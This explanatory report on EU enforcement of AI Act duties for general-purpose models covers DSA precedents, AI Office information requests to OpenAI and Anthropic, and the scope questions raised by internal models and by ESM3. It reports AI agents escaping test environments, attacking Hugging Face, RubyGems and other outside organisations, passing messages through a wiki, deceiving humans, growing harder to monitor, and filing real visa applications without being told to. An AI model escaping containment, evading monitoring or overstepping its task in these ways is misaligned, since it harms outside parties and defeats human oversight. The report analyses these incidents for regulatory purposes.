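| X | Transparency | Fine in December 2025 | €120 million; Commission approved an action plan in July 2026 |
| AliExpress | Risk management, advertising and affiliate programme | Commitments in June 2025 | Binding commitments, no fine |
| AliExpress | Illegal products | Fine in July 2026 | €550 million |
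| Temu | Risk assessment | Opened October 2024; preliminary findings July 2025; fine May 2026 | €200 million; Commission accepted an action plan in October 2026 |
| Meta | Scam advertisements | Opened April 2024; preliminary findings December 2026 | No final decision |

Other cases are continuing. The European Commission (2026) announced preliminary findings against TikTok in November. That same month, it issued further preliminary findings against Temu over illegal and unsafe products, according to Euronews' *EU warns Temu over failing to stop sale of illegal and unsafe* (2026).

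The Temu fine came almost 19 months after the Commission opened proceedings. At that pace, a case opened against an AI provider on 1 January 2027 would end in late July 2028, when the provider might have replaced the model several times. Temu called the fine disproportionate and objected that the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and no longer reflected its systems.

A fine doesn't immediately produce a better assessment either. Temu had three months to submit an action plan. The Commission accepted the plan on 26 October 2026, and Temu then had four months for an interim assessment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). The plan includes a risk analysis tailored to the platform and "reliable metrics" of whether the measures work. The interim assessment is due in late February 2027, 32 months after the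 Commission's first formal request for information. X went through a similar stage after its fine, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) shows. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models don't require an action plan after a fine, so the Commission would have to get a better risk model by other means.

The DSA allows larger fines than the AI Act, up to 6% of turnover, plus daily penalties while a company ignores a decision. But the Commission can remove an AI model much more easily than it can ban a platform. According to Peers, banning a platform requires a court's involvement and, in essence, the platform's refusal to remove illegal content. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request a model's withdrawal without going to court first.

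The two laws now overlap for OpenAI. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, so OpenAI must assess the service's systemic risks and submit to independent audits, and it faces the higher fines if it falls short. This gives the Commission a second way to challenge OpenAI's risk assessments, particularly on illegal content, elections and mental health. It won't help much with questions such as whether the underlying model could copy itself to another computer.

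### The incentive to sign the Code

Most disagreements about a risk model will probably never reach a formal decision. The AI Office can also influence providers by supervising them more or less closely, and it has promised easier treatment to signatories of the Code.

In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories increased trust and enforcement that focuses on the Code, according to Lawfare. Providers that haven't signed can expect more requests for information and more detailed ones. They may also receive more requests for access to their models, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

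These are statements of policy. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page says the guidelines aren't legally binding but will guide enforcement.

Signatories and non-signatories are treated differently partly because signatories send Model Reports, while the AI Office may have to request the same information piece by piece from a non-signatory such as Meta. These requests also create work for the small safety unit, which has to read the answers. If Meta replied with thousands of pages, that could mean more work for the AI Office than for Meta's lawyers.

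The promise of trust could also lead the AI Office to check only whether a signatory has completed each step of the Code, and so miss a poor analysis in a well-organised report. Trust is a better reason to start with an informal question than to examine the estimates less closely.

### Political and commercial limits

The Commission may hesitate to use its strongest powers because most of the leading providers are American. The US government has already objected to the Code and, as Saillofest reported, stopped Anthropic and OpenAI from submitting their latest models for independent evaluation. If the US government also barred them from giving the Commission access to their models, they would have to choose between disobeying it and risking an EU fine. A refusal could hardly be accidental, but the Commission would have to consider whether a large fine was proportionate.

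The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so it has other interests to protect with the US government when it considers fining an American AI company. An independent agency would be better insulated from trade pressure.

Such political pressure hasn't stopped the Commission from enforcing the DSA against American platforms. It fined X, and it issued its findings against Meta as recently as 3 December 2026. The pressure may still have affected the timing or size of fines in ways that outsiders can't see. AliExpress and Temu, both Chinese, received larger fines than X, but this isn't evidence that the Commission was lenient towards an American company, because their cases concerned dangerous products and X's concerned transparency.

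Companies can also go to court. Peers reports that Amazon and the German retailer Zalando challenged their designation under the DSA and lost in the EU's General Court, and that both have appealed. Amazon won a temporary suspension of its duty to publish information about advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned it. A similar suspension could matter more in an AI case, since even a few months may cover much of a model's commercial life.

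A provider can also keep a model out of the EU. Meta did so in 2024 by excluding companies and individuals based in the EU from its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images as well as text. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply, so the example shows that a large developer is willing to withhold a model from Europe, but not that it would do so because of the review of risk models.

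Leaving the EU market would be expensive. A company that earned a fifth of its €50 billion turnover there would give up €10 billion of revenue a year to avoid a maximum fine of €1.5 billion. Delaying one model for three months would cost far less, and European customers might blame the Commission for the wait. The threat of being ordered to withdraw a model also deters a company less if it is already prepared to launch elsewhere first. And a delay might not protect Europeans from the risk, because a criminal group outside the EU could use the model to attack a European hospital.

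## What has the AI Office asked providers since August 2026?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began. In the autumn it put separate questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked other organisations' systems. It has not published the requests or the replies, so the public record consists of the Commission's statements, press reports and an account by a lawyer who represents providers.

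### The incidents of the summer

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). On 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers began, senior Commission officials responded that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

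The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) assesses the Hugging Face breach. The panel is a UN body of 40 experts, separate from the EU's scientific panel. According to its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, people can lose control of an AI system if it has the wrong goal, is able to pursue that goal and works in surroundings that don't prevent it. These conditions resemble the propensities, capabilities and affordances in the Code's catalogue of risk sources. A provider that had worked through the catalogue would have had what it needed to describe a scenario like this one.

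The UN panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that agents trained with today's methods may develop their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they are doing. In a risk model, better containment lowers the probability of one step, the escape. An agent that hides its actions could also make later steps more likely, because the people who should stop it may not notice.

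### The first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, gives the most precise date for the first requests, Monday 24 August, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That date is consistent with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published two days later. In an interview for that article, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

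The document was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law and under the Digital Services Act, a simple request is the milder of two forms. The Commission can fine a company for answering it falsely, but not for failing to answer. If the company doesn't answer, the Commission can demand the information by formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar sequence for the AI Act, in which a provider that ignores the first request receives a second and risks a fine for not responding only if it ignores that one too. But Article 101 doesn't require a second request, so the Commission could fine a provider for ignoring the first.

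The Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier described two strands, as Cornelißen reports. One was about safety and security and the most advanced models, and the other mostly about copyright and transparency. The sources agree that more than 30 companies received something, but disagree about what:

- Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies got questions about copyright, and that some developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety.
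- A Reuters report, Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), has more than 30 companies receiving questions about safety and security first, and about copyright later.
- GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* gives the same total for both subjects together.

Euractiv's version is the most plausible. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, so the other recipients presumably did not. The Code's drafters had expected only 5 to 15 providers to have such models, so probably well under 30 companies had to explain how they manage systemic risk.

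Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither humans nor an AI can steal a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The copyright questions went to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions.

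The answers on security could change a risk estimate. In the invented ransomware example, safeguards reduced the expected loss from €240 million to €170 million. If someone stole the model and distributed it, those safeguards would no longer work, and the estimate could return to €240 million.

The subjects Virkkunen listed did not include the risk model itself. The additional questions about Article 55 may have covered it, but their wording is not public.

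### Who received them

The Commission has not named any recipient. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral didn't immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Virkkunen later confirmed to Reuters that Chinese companies were among the recipients. Formal requests are especially useful to the AI Office when dealing with developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are not listed as signatories of the Code and so haven't promised to send it Model Reports.

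It is less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients. Virkkunen said in August that the requests did not go to every provider, because the AI Office had been in very close dialogue with some of them for months. The European Commission calls these technical dialogues "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. According to Cornelißen, the August requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, while the Commission said it was in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic. When journalists asked in September, the Commission didn't say whether either had received a formal request.

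However, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. That description fits OpenAI and Anthropic, but also Google and the leading Chinese developers. Most likely, the AI Office began informally with OpenAI and Anthropic and sent them formal requests only in the autumn.

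### Incident reports and talk of recalls

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. According to Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed to Reuters two days later that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. Euractiv had reported by late August that OpenAI had also notified the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face breach. The Commission does not appear to have confirmed any report from Anthropic.

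Regnier declined to say when the report on the wiki had arrived. The date matters because OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the episode weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Under the Code, providers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to property. Leaving messages on a wiki doesn't clearly fall into either category. Nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can therefore tell whether the company reported late, on time or without being required to.

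Regnier said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and that providers have to be precise about the measures they intend to take.

He was blunter at the Commission's daily press briefing on 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. He said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could evaluate models, demand that providers reduce the risks and, "in extreme cases and where necessary", restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The same day, researchers published details of an attack that OpenAI agents had carried out in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

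Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents, and thinks a recall is unlikely but no longer unthinkable. Regnier was describing powers that Article 93 already gives the Commission, and he didn't threaten to recall any particular model. The Commission wouldn't discuss which versions of the models were available in the EU.

Requiring stronger containment would have addressed the cause of the summer's incidents more directly than a recall. The Hugging Face breach and the Claude attacks began in tests, which the companies could have continued even if their public products had been withdrawn from Europe.

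By early October, critics in the EU were saying that the Commission's enforcement was too slow and under-resourced. Virkkunen promised to keep enforcing the rules. At a conference summarised in Uuk's newsletter of 6 October, she referred to agents that during the summer had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived humans.

### From voluntary documents to formal questions

On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. The scientific panel held its special meeting on loss of control the same day.

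According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises, both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. This is the first publicly known case in which the AI Office used its new powers because a provider's own account had not satisfied it. The documents' shortcomings are not public and could range from missing technical logs to an unconvincing analysis of the risk.

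In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen described requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, largely the same subjects she had named in August. In her remarks to the scientific panel, she had been more specific about security, saying that the AI Office wanted to know whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin.

This question concerns a single step in a loss-of-control scenario. A provider can test it, for example by giving a capable agent an incentive to leave a closed environment and counting how often the agent escapes. A low count would be reassuring only about that agent in that environment, since a later model might find a way out that this one missed.

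Bot Mutiny, citing the Euronews article, reports that the panel's experts also thought leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices were inadequate. The experts saw that more capable models tended to drift further from their design objectives, and they feared that many incidents were going unreported.

An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October shows that incidents can be informative without causing much harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way across May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody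 had compromised its systems.

This would be hard to call a serious incident under the Code. A risk model should still account for it, because the AI model moved from an exercise to a real government website without being told to, and the same behaviour could do much more damage in a different task.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, sees a similar gap in the law. He argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but that future incidents may not meet the conditions for reporting. The AI Office would then learn of them only if the company volunteered the information or the Office asked for it.

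The US Federal Trade Commission also sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents on the day of Virkkunen's Dublin speech, Bot Mutiny reports, citing Axios. A few days earlier, a White House task force had told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Both companies therefore had to describe the same events to several authorities, which makes it riskier to leave something out of any one account.

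### Questions about risk assessment

In November, Rapporteur reported that the Commission had requested additional information from both companies, according to Uuk. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, confirms that the panel had contributed questions since its special meeting on 9 October. dpa-AFX had already reported a request on the day of the special meeting, so there were probably at least two rounds, with the panel's questions in the later one. That round may have gone out in October and become public only in November.

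Between them, the Commission's page and its spokesperson describe four subjects:

- all instances in which models had breached containment;
- whether the incidents affected the EU, and where;
- what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices as a result;
- reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The question about changes to risk assessment is the closest the AI Office is publicly known to have come to reviewing a provider's risk model. To answer it, the companies have to compare what they believed before the incidents with what they believe now. Suppose a company had estimated that one of its agents would break out of a test environment and attack an outsider about once in a thousand years. By that estimate, the probability of two such breaches in a single year, if they were independent, would have been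 about one in two million, so the company could hardly blame bad luck rather than its estimate.

The AI Office can also check the answer against documents it should already have. Under the Code, a signatory must update its Model Report if an incident materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risks. A company that said it had revised its assessment but had sent no update would need to explain why the revision didn't require one. If a company had improved its security but left its risk estimates unchanged, the AI Office could ask whether those estimates had ever allowed for an escape.

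The request for all breaches is broader than the duty to report serious incidents, because it also covers near misses and escapes that did no damage. But the number of breaches is hard to interpret without the number of tests. Twelve breaches would be a rate of 0.12% in 10,000 test runs, but 0.0012% in a million. Neither the Commission's page nor the spokesperson's reported remarks mention a question about how many tests the companies ran.

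A company can also count only the breaches it notices, so the question about monitoring is very important. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company's monitoring catches 60% of breaches. Twelve known cases then suggest a total of about 20. If a newer model is harder to monitor and the company catches only 20%, the same twelve cases suggest about 60. The company could therefore report a steady number of incidents while the real number tripled.

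OpenAI had already acknowledged this problem in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, and the UN panel expects it to grow as agents get better at hiding their activity.

The breach's effect on the EU matters to how severe the harm was, because the Act addresses systemic risk at Union level. It also matters to whether the Commission can act at all, because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during testing. The effect may take some work to establish. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Bot Mutiny, citing the Euronews article, reports that the breach affected customers in the EU.

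All four subjects follow from the incidents, so they deal with loss of control and cyberattacks. There is no public sign that the AI Office has asked either company to justify its estimates for biological weapons or manipulation in the same way. The scientific panel discussed both of these risks on 23 November, along with cyber risk, loss of control and evaluations, but it was still working out the scope of its first tasks.

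### The replies and possible proceedings

OpenAI and Anthropic have both answered. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg quoted a Commission spokesperson on 4 December as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The replies are not public. The outcome of the August requests is not public either, although Virkkunen told Reuters on 9 October that she was assessing the responses.

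The spokesperson's "only" implies the AI Office had not begun a formal evaluation of either company's models under Article 92. The tests by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, don't seem to be part of one. The AI Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation, and Uuk's summary of the Board's 18 November meeting includes a review of technological developments but no such consultation. This is weak evidence, because the Board could have been consulted confidentially or in writing. By 6 December 2026, no evaluation, proceedings or fine under the rules for general-purpose models had become public for any other provider either.

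According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Proceedings could open in December or slip to January. Opening them would start the procedure that can end in a fine, but would not mean that the Commission had found an infringement.

Bloomberg's sources also said that, although the Act exempts research, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then argue that the companies should have foreseen what their agents might do and prepared for it. The UN panel's brief would support that argument, since Bengio said researchers had long warned of the conditions that combined in the Hugging Face breach. A company could reply that it had considered an escape, judged it very unlikely on the evidence it had, and taken reasonable precautions.

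To decide between these arguments, the Commission would need the scenarios and estimates that the companies wrote before the tests. The known questions are mainly about what changed afterwards. The Commission would probably have to send another request, unless the replies or the Model Reports it already has include the earlier versions.

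## Which models and stages of development fall outside the review?

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI and Anthropic had to write such scenarios, because the summer's incidents happened during testing. The duty to assess systemic risk generally depends on a provider placing a model on the EU market, and a model that never leaves the company may not meet that condition. The duty also applies only to general-purpose models, so specialised models can fall outside it even if anyone can download them.

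### The exemption for research and testing

The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also exempts any research, testing or development activity before a provider puts a model on the market or an AI system into service.

Bot Mutiny reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thought it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. This second point is hard to rebut, because the Act defines both placing on the market and putting into service as kinds of supply, and nobody supplied OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face.

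In Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese commentary on unreleased models, Zhang Ying sees some room for interpretation but calls the law's reliance on release a structural flaw. Zhang argues that legislators had a finished product in mind, but developers keep improving existing frontier models and rarely train one from scratch, so a model still in development may already have all the capabilities of a finished one.

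### Duties that begin before release

Other provisions cover earlier stages. Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. According to a recital reproduced in *CHAPTER V*, a guide to the Act by the law firm Hannes Snellman, these risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle. Another recital, on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, deals with serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use".

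The Commission's guidelines for providers similarly treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its first large pre-training run, the phase in which it learns from raw data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that, under the guidelines, a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete.

But these provisions mainly determine how early the duties begin for a model that the Act covers. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, treats it as a separate question whether the Act covers a model that only the company's own staff use. A company that plans to sell a model can't ignore the dangers of developing it. If the company never intends to sell the model, the AI Office needs another argument for applying Article 55.

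One could argue that the guidelines treat development before and after release as a single lifecycle, so an unreleased version that a company builds from a model already on sale might count as part of the released model. That reading would cover many of the upgrades Zhang describes, but not a model that began with a new pre-training run.

### When internal use counts as release

The May 2026 version of Pistillo's analysis is a chapter of the Cambridge Commentary, a scholarly work on the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation" (Institute for Law &amp; AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026)).

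Pistillo's main argument for covering internal use is that it can count as placing a model on the market, so Article 55 would apply even if no customer ever uses the model. To make a model useful to its staff, a company connects it to tools, files and computing power, which turns it into an AI system. Under the Act, supplying a system for one's own use in the EU counts as putting it into service. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into such a system, the model should count as placed on the market.

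He also considers a more direct argument, that "placing on the market" includes supplying a model for use in the provider's own business. He finds this less persuasive because it would leave little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service. But he warns of an odd result if internal general-purpose models are excluded altogether, since the Act could then apply to an internal tool built on a weak, specialised model but not to one built on the company's most capable model.

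Pistillo's argument is weakest where it relies on Recital 97, because a recital can help to interpret a rule but can't override it. The recital also exempts a provider's own model if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote, although it could exclude much of the internal use he wants to include. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential for a product or service offered to third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

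Much therefore depends on the meaning of "essential". Pistillo mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent built on the company's Gemini models. Google said the agent had made its data centres more efficient and improved the training of the models underlying the agent. Google could argue that it could sell Gemini without AlphaEvolve. That argument becomes less convincing as a company relies more on agents to build what it sells.

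Location may also matter, because Pistillo's argument is strongest if staff in an EU office use the system. If only staff in California use it, the Act might still apply to the system when colleagues in Europe use its output, but the provision on output refers to AI systems, not general-purpose models.

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. She cites OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. If the Act doesn't cover that model, the Commission loses its most direct way of arguing that OpenAI should have assessed the risk.

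### Research that would remain exempt

Even on Pistillo's reading, Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The Act doesn't define scientific research, but a recital distinguishes it from research aimed at a product. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research is done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production.

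Applied to AI, this would exempt small models that researchers build to study how models work internally, and "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to have a fault such as a hidden goal. It would not exempt work on using processors more efficiently or on fixing weaknesses in a current product. Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and a discovery made out of curiosity may end up in the next commercial model.

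There are good reasons to protect such research. A model organism with a hidden goal is unsafe by design, so a rule that allowed research only when the model's systemic risks were acceptable could block a useful experiment. If each risky test required a full assessment, companies might also run fewer of them and discover a dangerous ability only after release. These reasons are much weaker for an agent that works for months on a company's ordinary software and has access to its internal systems.

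### What the dispute means for a risk model

On the narrow reading, the AI Office would learn about internal use mainly from the Model Reports for models that reach the market. The Code requires providers to describe in these reports how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This information can arrive late. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and Pistillo cites an estimate by METR that companies' internal models are about two months ahead of public ones on average.

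On the broad reading, the provider would need a risk model before its staff began using the AI model. Unlike the earlier ransomware example, the scenarios may involve no criminal and no customer, so checking customers' identities would not prevent the harm. A scenario might start with an agent that can edit the company's code. The provider would then estimate how likely the agent is to misuse that access, get past the monitoring and reach an outside network.

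A risk model that starts at release could miss much of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs a new agent on 500,000 internal tasks before release, and the agent escapes once in every 100,000 tasks. The company should expect five escapes in that period. If better containment then cuts the rate to one in ten million, the first ten million customer tasks would add one more expected escape. A risk model limited to public use would leave out five of the six.

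The Commission's position seems to fall between the two readings. An official told Euronews anonymously that "we won't enforce in the testing phase," but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a lab.

This position would let the AI Office respond to the worst incidents without supervising every experiment. But the provider's duty would depend on the event that a risk model is supposed to anticipate, so a company wouldn't learn that it should have assessed the risk of an escape until one had happened. The Act also doesn't treat an effect on the market as equivalent to placing a model on it. The Commission would have a firmer basis for acting if the escaped model later went on sale, because Article 55 would then cover the risks from its development.

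California's law is clearer on this point. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally, as Pistillo notes. According to Huxiu, an Illinois law passed in July 2026 also covers development, although the main disclosure duties in both states begin when a company deploys a model.

### ESM3 and the definition of a general-purpose model

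A specialised model may fall outside the review even after its release. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a model for designing proteins made by EvolutionaryScale. A user provides part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 predicts the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. The two larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion, are available only through an API with safety filters.

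ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict their structures and identify their functions, but the Act doesn't specify whether several tasks within one science count as "significant generality". Even the smallest version of ESM3 has more than a billion parameters, the threshold given in one of the Act's recitals as a sign of such generality.

The Commission's guidelines are less favourable to including ESM3. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose these criteria because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it considers that no other medium gives them such a wide range of abilities. Its examples of models outside the definition include those built only to play chess or to model weather or physical systems. ESM3 works with proteins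 instead of human language, so it doesn't meet the language criterion.

Qureshi and colleagues believe that even the smallest version passes the compute criterion, with 1.07 × 10^24 operations. This doesn't fit the other figures they give. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token (unit of data):

6 × 1.4 billion parameters × 771 billion tokens ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 operations

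To reach 10^23 FLOP, the small model would have had to train on the full dataset more than 15 times. The published figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. The small model, which anyone can download, therefore probably fails both of the Commission's criteria, and removing the language criterion alone might not bring it within the review.

### How much risk ESM3 adds

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. If each of those four steps became 10% more likely to succeed, the attack would become 46% more likely to succeed. The probability of a successful attack could still be very small if the attacker had little chance of obtaining a laboratory and the right materials.

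Qureshi and colleagues based their four qualitative judgements on ESM3's documentation, not on experiments, and they acknowledge that their chain simplifies the practical obstacles. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. The paper makes a reasonable case for requiring a risk assessment, but it doesn't show that ESM3 is dangerous.

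### Four proposed remedies

The quickest remedy would be for the Commission to read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk. It can designate models below the compute threshold, and the Act's criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. The guidelines don't rule this out, because they aren't binding and call for case-by-case assessment. But EvolutionaryScale could challenge the decision in court, and the Commission would have to explain why it had departed from the criteria in its own guidelines.

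Qureshi and colleagues would therefore combine a designation with new guidelines. The Commission could drop the language criterion, add an exception to it, or recognise models that perform many distinct tasks within one field. Amending the Act to let the Commission designate dangerous models, whether or not they are general-purpose, would be a more robust solution but would take much longer. The fourth option is to use other laws, such as export controls or the proposed EU Biotech Act, though export controls wouldn't stop someone inside the EU from misusing a model already there.

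None of these changes would recover copies of the small version that people have already downloaded. They would help more with future models, because developers could assess the risk before deciding whether to publish the parameters.

### The case for keeping specialised models out

A university laboratory can tell at once that its protein model doesn't meet the language criterion. If performing many tasks within one science were enough to make a model general-purpose, developers of chemistry or weather models might also need legal advice, and the AI Office's small safety unit would have to decide many more borderline cases.

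The Code would also be a poor fit for a model that only designs proteins. It requires signatories to assess all four specified risks, and two of these, harmful manipulation and loss of control, make little sense for such a model. A law on biotechnology could instead focus on dangerous sequences, access to the model and the companies that manufacture DNA.

The AI Office can still examine part of the risk through the language models it supervises. A chatbot could help a novice operate ESM3 and interpret the results, and the Code requires providers to consider the tools their models can access. A provider's risk model for biological weapons should therefore include a scenario in which someone uses the two together. The risk model wouldn't cover a trained biologist who uses ESM3 without a chatbot.
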